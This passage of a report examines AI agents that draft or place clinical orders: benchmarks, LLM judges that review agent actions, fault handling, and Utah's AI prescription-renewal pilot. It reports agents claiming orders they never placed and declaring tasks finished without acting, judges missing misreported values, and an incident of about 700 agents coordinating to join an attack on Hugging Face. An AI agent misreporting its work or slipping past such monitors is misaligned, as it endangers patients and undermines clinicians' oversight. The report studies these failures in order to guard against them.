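Judging drafts by how little clinicians edit them can also hide the problem. Miller says Epic has focused on reducing "edit distance", or how much a clinician changes a draft. Abridge, which also makes note-drafting software, said in a statement to KFF Health News, quoted by HealthDay, that it monitors clinicians' edits too. Fewer edits may mean that the drafts have improved, or that clinicians have stopped reading them. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, many of the unedited drafts were wrong.

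Hospitals can make the clinician's signature a more meaningful check in several ways, though the evidence for them varies. Critics of draft-and-sign sometimes conclude instead that hospitals should either trust the agent or not use it.

Showing the evidence beside each draft order is probably the most popular proposal. If the agent proposes a last apixaban dose on Monday, it can display the clinic letter, the kidney test and the date of surgery. This makes checking quicker, but clinicians can still sign without checking. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested AI explanations in a randomised study of 457 clinicians. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The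 explanations were coloured areas on chest X-rays, so quoted sentences from a chart might work better, but this needs testing.

Limiting the number of drafted orders has some indirect support. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder in an electronic record fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational and did not cover AI-drafted orders, but it fits the concern of Muhammad Siddiqui, a hospital chief information officer, who told Becker's Hospital Review that "noisy" or inconsistent AI can undermine clinicians' trust. A hospital could begin by letting agents draft only the kinds of order that clinicians usually accept, and by keeping orders such as stopping an anticoagulant out of batch signing. Clinicians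 could still sign routine blood tests in a batch, since signing 12 of them one by one would add clicks with little benefit.

Active confirmation has the best evidence, at least for identifying the patient. In *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues ran a randomised trial of two safeguards in an ordinary ordering system. They counted how often a clinician withdrew an order and soon placed the same one for another patient, a sign that the first had been a mistake. An alert that asked clinicians to confirm the patient's identity with a click reduced the odds of this by about 16%, and making them type in the patient's initials, sex and age reduced them by about 40%.

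For a surgical plan, the equivalent would be for the surgeon to enter the patient, procedure and side before seeing the agent's version, so that the software could compare the two. If the draft listed the wrong hip, a surgeon who copied from it would repeat the error. No comparable trial seems to have tested this for the procedure or side in AI-drafted plans, but checking a booking against a separately written consent form relies on the same principle. Entering the details separately takes time, so a hospital would probably reserve it for orders where a mistake could do serious harm.

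A hospital can test how well clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted orders by occasionally inserting a faulty draft into a clinician's list and recording whether the clinician rejects it. A technical block would stop the faulty order from reaching the pharmacy. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Biro and colleagues showed that this method can measure missed errors in a simulation, but it is unknown whether using it routinely would make clinicians more careful. Because a failure of the block could harm a patient, it would be safer to start with a training copy of the record system.

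A hospital would learn more from even this simple measurement than from counting signatures. If surgeons caught 19 of 20 planted wrong-side errors, the hospital would have good reason to rely on their review. If they caught seven, the signature would still identify who was responsible, but the hospital would need another safeguard for the patient.

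## Tests of agents that write clinical orders

Clinicians who review drafts miss some of the errors, so it matters how many wrong orders an agent produces. Researchers measure this in simulated hospital records, where a wrong order can't reach a patient. Much of this work builds on MedAgentBench, a test environment that Jiang and colleagues released in January 2025.

### What MedAgentBench asks an agent to do

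MedAgentBench has 300 tasks in ten families of 30, covering about 100 patients. Five families only involve looking things up. The other five can require the agent to write to the record:

- record a measurement such as blood pressure
- refer a patient to orthopaedic surgery
- order magnesium if the last level is recent and low
- order potassium and a follow-up blood test if the last level is low
- repeat a test if the last result is more than a year old

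Jiang and colleagues give the agent one attempt at each task because they reason that a single wrong action can have serious consequences. A grading program then compares the agent's answers with reference answers and checks its orders against rules.

The overall score depends mostly on tasks that don't require the agent to write anything. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, count only 67 tasks that require a write, of which 60 are in the two families that always require one and seven are among the 90 tasks that depend on a laboratory result. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reports that only three tasks require a medication order. In principle, an agent that never wrote anything could score 78%, and one that never prescribed could score 99%.

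### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. Later scores are much higher:

| Model | Score | How the agent worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.67% | Original set-up: the model types out each web request itself |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | Second version: new instructions, worked examples, memory and ready-made tools |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | Built-in tool calling with three tools: read, write and finish |
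| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | The same three tools |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | The same three tools |
| Cura 1T | 94.0% | The same three tools |

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the GPT-4.1 result, citing the paper on the benchmark's second version. The last four results come from *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company that developed the Cura model.

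Models have clearly improved, but the table can't show by how much because the software around them also changed. GPT-4.1 scores higher than GPT-5.5, although it is about a year older. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters passed 45% of its runs in Ghafouri's tests. A Qwen3 model a quarter of that size solved 87.8% of the tasks set by Zhan and colleagues, who used different software and grading.

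The second version may also use different tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe it as a new agent set-up in the same environment, but *GRASP* (2026) describes it as adding multi-step decisions, coordinated writes and safety protocols. If the *GRASP* description is right, the 91% is not a score on the original test.

*MedHarnessBench* (2026) tested agents with extra software support designed for health care. With this support, GPT-5.4 completed more of the intermediate steps on one set of administrative tasks (63.3% instead of 54.3%), but its success rate on whole tasks fell from 26.7% to 10.5%.

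Cura 1T's first place is weak evidence that it is the best model for this work. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 by only one task out of 300. Chen and colleagues kept the test tasks out of its training data, but they trained it on synthetic examples of the same kinds of write request and used benchmark scores to decide which rounds of training to keep. A version trained only for this benchmark reached 97.3%, which suggests that training on the format can bring a model close to a perfect score.

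The format causes many of the errors. Chen and colleagues found that their starting model often chose the right clinical action but left out a required field or used a wrong code. In one referral to orthopaedic surgery, it marked the priority as "routine" when the task required the most urgent level. A hospital would want an agent to fill in these fields correctly, but that is a different skill from deciding whether the patient needs surgery.

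### An order that goes nowhere

MedAgentBench reports success for orders that it never sends to its record server, and Chen and colleagues' version doesn't carry them out either.

In FHIR, an order for a test or referral goes to an address ending in "/ServiceRequest", but agents sometimes sent it to the server's general address. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical order to both addresses to see what the server would have done. It created the order sent to the "/ServiceRequest" address and rejected the other with an error. The benchmark would have returned a success message for both.

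The grader catches this mistake. None of the 251 passing runs in their study used an address that the server would have refused. The false success message may even understate agents' ability, because a real error message would give them a chance to correct the request.

However, a high score doesn't show that a hospital's system would accept the order. That system might also check the agent's permissions, look for a duplicate or require a reason for the order. An accepted order could still be unsafe, since a server can store a correctly formatted request for an X-ray of the wrong hip.

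### The same task five times

A single attempt can't show whether an agent would do the same thing again, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each task five times with identical inputs. They used the first ten tasks from each of the five families that can involve a write. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each next word. The model nearly always picks the most likely word at 0.05 and varies more at 0.7.

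They compared the orders themselves as well as the pass marks. A task counts towards the comparison if the agent placed an order in at least one of its five runs. The two main measures are:

- *Order-set divergence*: the share of these tasks in which the five runs did not all produce the same set of orders, sent to the same address. A run with no order counts as different from a run with one.
- *Omission split*: the share in which the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others.

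Suppose an agent has to order a blood count for the hip patient. It places the correct order in three runs, sends the order to the wrong address in the fourth, and orders nothing in the fifth. The task counts as divergent and as an omission split. If the fifth run had been correct, the task would still be divergent but would not be an omission split.

| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
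|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Order-set divergence | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Omission split | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average pass rate, all 50 tasks | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the agent's orders differed across the five runs of each of the 43 tasks, and in 26 tasks it placed no order in some runs. In most of the runs without an order, the agent declared that it had finished. Some of these runs may have been right, because three of the task families call for an order only in certain cases. But the correct action was the same in all five runs of a task, so the agent must have been wrong in at least one run of each task.

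One differing run out of five is enough to make a task divergent, and more runs would make divergence more likely, so "all 43" is less extreme than it sounds. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task disagree. If four runs match and one differs, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, which gives 0.4. The average for Llama at 0.7 was 0.78, so most pairs differed.

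Some of the differences would have changed what the record contained. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run put both numbers under the code for systolic pressure (the upper number). Another put 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number), and a third put 77 there. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug, while another created an entry for a measurement.

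The benchmark's pass-or-fail grading often hid differences between runs. In 22 of the 43 tasks where Llama's actions differed across runs, all five runs failed.

These rates are weak evidence about frontier models (the strongest available). Both models in the study have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to run on a consumer graphics card. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Medmarks* that the same degree of compression consistently lowered scores on medical tests. The agents also had to write out web requests themselves, which later set-ups avoid. Above all, they failed most of their tasks. No agent passed all five runs of a task while changing the substance of its order, so the study shows only that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that a frontier model might show none of this inconsistency.

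The study is still relevant to hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company, because they might run models of this size themselves. Setting the temperature to zero may not fully solve the problem. At that setting, 20 identical requests always produced identical text when the researchers processed them one at a time, but the text sometimes varied when other requests ran alongside, as on a busy hospital server. The researchers tested this with short clinical questions, not orders.

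### Planting errors to test the checkers

Clinicians would take too long to read everything an agent does, so developers increasingly use a second language model as a judge. The judge reads a record of the agent's actions and decides whether they were correct and safe. A hospital could use a similar model to approve or block an agent's actions before they take effect, so it is important to know which errors such judges miss.

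Ghafouri took 193 correct MedAgentBench runs, some produced by agents and some scripted, and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

Simply counting the errors a judge catches would reward one that flags everything. Ghafouri therefore used *paired discrimination*, which compares each faulty run with its correct original:

paired discrimination = (pairs where only the faulty run is flagged − pairs where only the correct run is flagged) ÷ all pairs

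In a hypothetical set of 60 pairs, a judge flags only the faulty run in 42 pairs, only the correct run in 3, both runs in 10 and neither in 5. Its score is (42 − 3) ÷ 60, or 0.65. It catches 52 of the 60 errors (87%) but also flags 13 of the 60 correct runs (22%). A judge that flagged every run would catch all 60 errors but score zero, because it would also flag all 60 correct runs.

**What the judge can see.** The judges' performance depended heavily on the evidence they received. The table gives the average results when Ghafouri told them to examine each step:

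| Evidence shown | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that sees only the final answer cannot detect an error that leaves the answer unchanged. It still flagged more than half of the correct runs, so its warnings were useless. When given the full history, including the agent's reasoning, the judge scored 0.75 overall.

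The record's responses helped judges considerably because they could compare the agent's claims with the data. The agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result and made judges worse at noticing misreported values, possibly because a confident explanation makes a wrong number look right. A hospital that shows reviewers the agent's explanation without the chart data may therefore be leaving out the more useful information.

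**Errors caught by each method.** Ghafouri also ran the benchmark's grader and a rule-based checker she wrote, which looks for problems such as the wrong patient, a wrong dose or a missing laboratory check. In the last column, an error counts as caught if most of the six judges flagged it after seeing the full history.

| Planted error | Cases | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Most judges |
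|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Action contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Agent claims an order it never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
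| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, because it assessed only the order and not how the agent reached it. An agent might likewise propose the right day for the hip patient's last apixaban tablet without looking up her kidney function. The same timing would be wrong for a patient whose kidneys work poorly.

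This also happened in runs without planted errors. Of the 587 such runs that the grader accepted, the checker flagged nine (1.5%). In all nine, the agent was correct to order nothing but had never retrieved the result that justified that decision.

Together, the checker and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the planted errors without the benchmark's reference answers, which a hospital would not have for a live patient. One or the other caught every error in seven of the eight types, so the errors they missed must all have been misreported values, about a dozen of the 60 such cases. If an agent gives the hip patient's haemoglobin as 130 when the recorded value is 103, the surgeon might not order the treatment the patient needs before the operation.

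Some judges detected such contradictions but still gave a verdict of "safe". In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation identified the reported value as wrong. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses despite being tuned for medicine, while the other five judges missed none.

Ghafouri gives no false-alarm rate for the combination that caught 97%. Individual judges with the full history flagged 1% to 14% of correct runs. The checker could not add false alarms in this test because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs. In a hospital, the checker would probably flag some correct work too.

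When errors are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can give mostly false warnings. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in 100 contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. If one run in 20 did, 63% would be. Surgeons may soon stop reading the warnings if three out of four are false.

The 97% is probably also higher than a hospital would achieve. The tasks were short, each faulty run contained a single error, and the same researcher designed both the errors and the checker. Of the 34 correct runs with a medication order, 32 were scripted, so the dose results are weak evidence of how agents themselves get doses wrong. Still, the comparison is a good argument for using fixed rules alongside a language model. The rules caught twice as many misreported values as the judges did, but they missed every wrong code, and the judges caught them all.

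### PhysicianBench: orders that change the record

*PhysicianBench* stores the agent's orders, which fixes one of MedAgentBench's main weaknesses. Each task has its own copy of the record server, and grading programs check the record's contents afterwards. The 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and they take an average of 27 tool calls each.

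GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and there are nearly seven per task. An agent that passed each checkpoint 90% of the time would therefore complete only about half of the tasks. A failed task can mean either a missing monitoring plan or a dangerous prescription. The researchers found that outright wrong conclusions were rare in the two leading models.

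The researchers ran every task three times, which gives better evidence about consistency in strong models than the study of Llama and Qwen. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 28 tasks, which account for 84 of its roughly 139 successful runs. The other 55 must come from tasks it solved only once or twice, so there were at least 28 such tasks. On more than a quarter of the benchmark, a single run would therefore have given a misleading picture of one of the strongest models of spring 2026. The researchers do not report whether the orders themselves changed between runs.

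About half of all failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, and about a fifth involved carrying out an action. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, it was most often because they described it correctly in their notes but never created the order. For the hip patient, an agent might write a note to stop apixaban after Monday evening but create no matching order. A nurse who reads the note might assume that someone has already placed the order.

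Newer models would probably score higher. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested six agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 75 other health care tasks. It reports steady improvement from one model generation to the next, with considerable room for more.

### When the reply gets lost

The tests so far assume that the hospital's systems work properly. Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when they don't. Their benchmark, MedToolFault, takes MedAgentBench's tasks, carries out the writes and introduces six kinds of fault:

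- a changed interface
- a temporary error
- outdated or incomplete data
- another patient's data
- conflicting sources
- a write whose outcome is unknown

The test covered eight small open models, one of them in two modes. The models failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the trials with a fault, counting only tasks that the model could solve without one.

The unknown outcome is the most awkward fault for an agent that places orders. Suppose the agent orders a blood count for the hip patient, and the connection times out. The agent gets the same message whether the order never arrived or the server stored it and only the reply was lost. The patient may have two orders if the agent tries again, or none if it doesn't. A second blood count does little harm, but a second dose of a drug could be harmful.

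Zhan and colleagues built a safeguard called MedGuard, which sits between the agent and its tools. Before each write, it searches the record for equivalent entries, and after a timeout it searches again. If exactly one new match has appeared, it treats the order as placed. If none has appeared, it tries once more. Otherwise, it reports that the outcome is uncertain. MedGuard also checks the data that the agent reads, for example whether a result belongs to the right patient.

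In 60 trials where the order had gone through but the reply was lost, MedGuard produced no duplicate orders with any model. Simply retrying after a timeout produced duplicates in 51 of the 60 with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Across all faults, MedGuard raised the success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on tasks that a model could normally solve.

MedGuard assumes that a stored order is visible immediately and that nobody else is placing the same order, but a hospital may not meet these conditions. When the researchers delayed the point at which stored orders became visible, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed every trial. When a second program placed the same order, the best of the four succeeded in only half of the trials. In a real hospital, a nurse and an agent could easily order the same blood count within a minute of each other.

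MedGuard also made some agents more dangerous. Zhan and colleagues counted trials that left a forbidden change in the record, such as a duplicate or incorrect entry. Out of 202 trials that required an action, MedGuard reduced this number from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but raised it from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate set of tasks, MedGuard eliminated forbidden changes for Qwen3.5-9B, but the model's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent kept repeating invalid requests and never placed the orders. Tests therefore need to count missing necessary orders as well as harmful changes.

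### Orders for the wrong patient

An agent can write an otherwise correct order in the wrong patient's chart. In Ghafouri's experiment, both the checker and the judges caught all 60 of these errors. This was a fairly easy test, because the patient number in the faulty request did not match the one in the task.

Identifying the patient is harder when the record is inconsistent, for instance when a name and a date of birth belong to different people. Klang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity*. Zhan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that agents write to a record despite such inconsistencies, and Bellibatlu and colleagues cite it in reference to agents that act without noticing identity errors.

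The safe response would be to stop and ask a person. Most benchmarks reward an agent for finishing the task, so they may penalise it for stopping. A useful test would include some cases where the agent should write nothing, and others where a harmless difference, such as a missing middle name, should not delay the order.

### No test of surgical plans or schedules

MedAgentBench, PhysicianBench and MedToolFault don't test whether an agent can safely change a surgical plan or an operating schedule. The closest task is MedAgentBench's referral to orthopaedic surgery, which comes before anyone has planned or booked an operation. PhysicianBench gives agents a tool for creating appointments, but its four types of task are diagnosis, prescribing, treatment planning, and further investigation of a patient's condition or risk.

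Neither MedAgentBench nor PhysicianBench can test the most important case, changing an existing booking, such as moving a hip replacement. Their tools let agents search for entries and create new ones, but not update them.

Task design is another obstacle. Each MedAgentBench or PhysicianBench task is built around one patient, but swapping two operations affects at least two patients. A realistic test would have to include everything that depends on the booking, from the anticoagulant instructions to the surgeon's rota, and check whether the agent had dealt with all of it. A grader that checked only the final booking would accept the Tuesday operation, as a surgical time-out might.

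## Agents that are allowed to book, reschedule or prescribe

Some hospitals already let agents change live bookings, though benchmarks may not cover rescheduling. Becker's Hospital Review reports that AI agents cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments in the call centre at Intermountain Health, a group of 33 hospitals based in Salt Lake City.

There is a good argument for letting agents book and reschedule clinic appointments. These appointments usually have few dependencies, and staff change them all day under fairly simple rules. The patient is also on the line and can object to a wrong date before the call ends. In the earlier example, the agent moved the hip patient's operation without anyone asking her first.

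Becker's gives no error rate for these agents. Intermountain has figures for another agent, which sorts requests for IT support. It handled more than 150,000 requests in five months and, by the hospital group's own estimate, saved 20,000 staff hours, or about eight minutes per request. However, a misdirected IT request does much less harm than a missed appointment.

HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents for pre-admission testing before surgery. It reports that patients accept them surprisingly well and that staff can care for more patients, but it has not extended them beyond the departments that now use them. Patients may also bring their own agents. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer says that health systems must either block these agents or build their own.

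### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah lets an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. State law normally reserves this for licensed prescribers, but Utah can waive such rules for a limited trial. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

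Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. All three parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft.

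The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs and supplements. Some, such as melatonin and vitamin E, carry little risk, but the list also includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which make bleeding more likely. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state later removed two drugs, without naming them.

If the hip patient lived in Utah and asked for more apixaban, the process would be:

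1. An outside service verifies her identity.
2. She photographs the label or bottle. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, an American network that carries prescription data. If the dose or schedule has changed, the request goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. The system asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
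5. If guidelines support a renewal, the system prepares one for her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

None of these steps requires the patient's hospital record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office considered whether to make access to the record a condition of the trial. Without it, the system depends on the patient to mention that she is about to have surgery or that her kidney function has fallen.

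**Three stages of review.** Doctors' involvement shrinks as the trial progresses:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first phase differently, as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. A total of 250 patients across 192 drugs would average little more than one per drug, so the first phase could end without including anyone on apixaban. Counting each class separately would mean 250 reviews for the five drugs that the agreement groups as anticoagulants and antiplatelets.

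The monthly sample could easily miss rare errors. If ten of 10,000 renewals in a month were harmful, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 65%. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, but it sets no minimum agreement rate for moving to the next phase.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

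Out of 1,000 requests, this would mean about 65 renewals for which a doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and about 87 unnecessary referrals. The renewals are the better guide to what would change if doctors stopped checking beforehand. Most of those 65 patients might have come to no harm, but for someone on apixaban, the missing result could be the kidney test that determines whether the dose is safe.

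The doctors based their judgements on the information the system had gathered, so their agreement can't show whether the system had failed to ask about something important. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the trial, adds that the results come from a limited number of cases.

Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. This figure, the company's best known, is even weaker evidence because the cases were urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals, and both founders co-wrote the study.

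About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with doctors as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses in the system under deliberate attack, though the state judged harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

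The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. The state refused, mainly because a doctor still reviewed every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a fair defence of the first phase, but it does not apply to the later ones.

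Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, argues that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor expands an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. The contract leaves patients free to sue, but it protects the doctor named on a renewal from licensing action if that doctor only supplied the name and relied on the AI. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry a doctor's name even though no doctor had read it beforehand.

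In October 2026, Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation in the Utah trial before it reached the pharmacy. So the best-known American example of an AI prescriber has so far worked much like the draft orders from Oracle and Epic. The agreement was for 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to a year. HealthDay wrote in November that Utah had kept the programme.

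Utah has approved other trials. In one, Nolla Health's app began writing initial prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels on 5 October. Until the app has served 100 patients, a doctor must check each prescription before it goes out. With the following 400, the doctor looks at the prescriptions only afterwards, once a week, and from then on checks a monthly sample of at least 10%. Starting a treatment is a bigger decision than continuing one, but a wrong acne cream is much less dangerous than a wrong anticoagulant. The licensing board chose the physician who oversees the reviews, which makes them more independent.

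The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two further trials, one for renewals and one for pelvic floor exercise plans. It also mentions agreements for future trials with two large health systems, which Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) identifies as Intermountain and University of Utah Health.

### Giving agents control of operating-room time

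*Artificial intelligence agents in orthopaedics* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team of agents for surgery. One would estimate each patient's risk, another would allocate operating-room time across departments, a third would pass information between patients, surgeons and administrators, and another would coordinate them. In trauma care, such a system would have to change the schedule as emergencies arrived, moving urgent cases forward and redistributing resources.

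When a patient with an open fracture arrives at 2 p.m., someone has to find a room, a team and equipment, and usually has to postpone another operation. Software could compare every room in seconds, a task that might take a theatre manager several phone calls.

The proposal is a review article with Level V evidence, the lowest grade, and reports no trial of the system. It also doesn't establish that the agent should make the change itself. A manager could choose between two or three proposed schedules in about a minute, much less time than it would take to prepare the patient and the room. The choice also involves deciding whose operation can wait, which the surgeons and anaesthetists may need to discuss.

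Tsipursky (2026) warns in *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* that limiting each agent separately may not limit what several agents can do together. He cites an incident outside health care in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents found a message board that let them coordinate, then took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. A hospital's scheduling agents would have much less freedom, but a communication agent could still tell a patient about a new date that no one had approved.

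Operating-room software can already make some schedule changes without AI. Many hospitals reserve blocks of theatre time for particular surgeons, and a fixed rule releases unused blocks a set number of days beforehand. This doesn't reschedule any patients.

A hospital considering a commercial scheduling product therefore needs to know whether it releases empty time, sends staff a proposed booking, or moves a booked patient, since "schedule optimisation" could describe any of these. How the product connects to the hospital's system can help show which. For example, Epic's published FHIR list includes reading and searching scheduled surgeries, so an outside product that changes them would probably need another route into the system.

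### What it costs to withhold access

Keeping agents out of the schedule has a cost. The longest delays in the 2012 study of booking errors cost at least $16 a minute. At that rate, an empty two-hour slot would waste roughly $1,900. This is a crude estimate based on one institution's figures for delays, and it leaves out the effect on the patient who could have had surgery in that slot.

Waiting for approval can also mean losing an opportunity. If someone cancels the next morning's operation at 6 p.m., an agent could contact other patients that evening. A proposal that waits overnight in a clerk's inbox would probably come too late to fill the slot.

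Approvals also take staff time. If a clerk needed one minute to approve each of 300 appointment changes a day, approvals would take five hours. Repeated approvals would also make the clerk less attentive, as repeated electronic reminders do. A clerk who has approved 299 harmless changes may not look closely at the 300th, so requiring approval for everything could weaken the checks that matter most.

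Delays can harm patients. If the hip patient runs out of apixaban while her renewal waits for a doctor, her risk of a stroke rises. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. The proposal also cites estimates that patients who don't take medicines as prescribed cost the US $100 billion to $300 billion a year. That total covers every reason for missing a dose, including cost and side effects, so it is little help in estimating what faster renewals would save.

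The best measured benefit comes from a much narrower permission, which is to set only the planned duration of each operation. In the Memorial Sloan Kettering trial, letting a model do this cut the average delay for patients later on the list by about two-thirds. A hospital may therefore gain a good deal by letting software control that one field, without letting it control the rest of the booking.

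### Grading by harm and by reversibility

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, sort agents' work into four tiers of increasing potential harm to patients:

- R0: administrative and operational work
- R1: information for patients
- R2: support for clinical decisions
- R3: direct intervention or time-critical action

A separate scale describes autonomy. An A0 agent only makes suggestions, and an A1 agent prepares drafts for a person to approve. An A2 agent carries out limited actions after automatic checks but needs human authorisation for sensitive steps. An A3 agent completes whole tasks without approval at each step. Doctronic's system is at A1 in its first phase and would be close to A3 in its third.

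The opinion article *Healthcare AI Governance* (Hughes, 2026) proposes a different test, based on whether anyone can reverse the action, whether it affects a live system of record, and how far its effects spread before a person sees it.

The table applies both to five actions. The survey does not grade these actions individually, so the tiers follow from its definitions.

| Action | Harm tier | Reversibility | Stricter test |
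|---|---|---|---|
| Send a clinic reminder | R1 | Nobody can recall it, but a second message can correct it | Similar |
| Move a clinic appointment | R0 | Usually easy while the old time is free | Reversibility, slightly |
| Fill an empty operating slot | R0 | Easy until a patient accepts it and starts to prepare | Reversibility |
| Move a booked operation | R0 | Easy on screen, but often impossible once people have acted on the new date | Reversibility, by a wide margin |
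| Change the side of an operation | R2 or R3 | Easy until someone acts on it; the harm may be permanent after the incision | Harm |

The tests conflict most on the last two rows, and in opposite directions. Moving the hip replacement counts as administrative work, so it falls in the lowest harm tier, although the earlier example shows that it could be dangerous for two patients. Changing "left" to "right" takes seconds to reverse, so a hospital that looked only at the database entry might treat it as trivial, but reversing it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

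R0 describes a type of work, although the tiers are meant to rank harm. Xu and colleagues write that the main risks in administration are "operational and legal rather than clinical". This is reasonable for billing, but not for deciding when a patient has surgery. Tsipursky makes the same point about scheduling, discharge and messages to patients, which can all affect when and how people receive care. Even booking an ordinary clinic appointment can be a clinical decision, as in Kelly's example of the swollen leg.

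The survey's table of minimum controls includes R0 only for agents that suggest or draft, although another of its tables puts hospital automation at A2. A hospital with call-centre agents like Intermountain's would therefore find no minimum controls that match both the agents' risk tier and their autonomy.

The reversibility test should also cover what an agent reads and passes on, because nobody can reverse a disclosure of private data. Hughes considers a write credential more dangerous than read-only access to the live record, but read-only access can still lead to such a disclosure.

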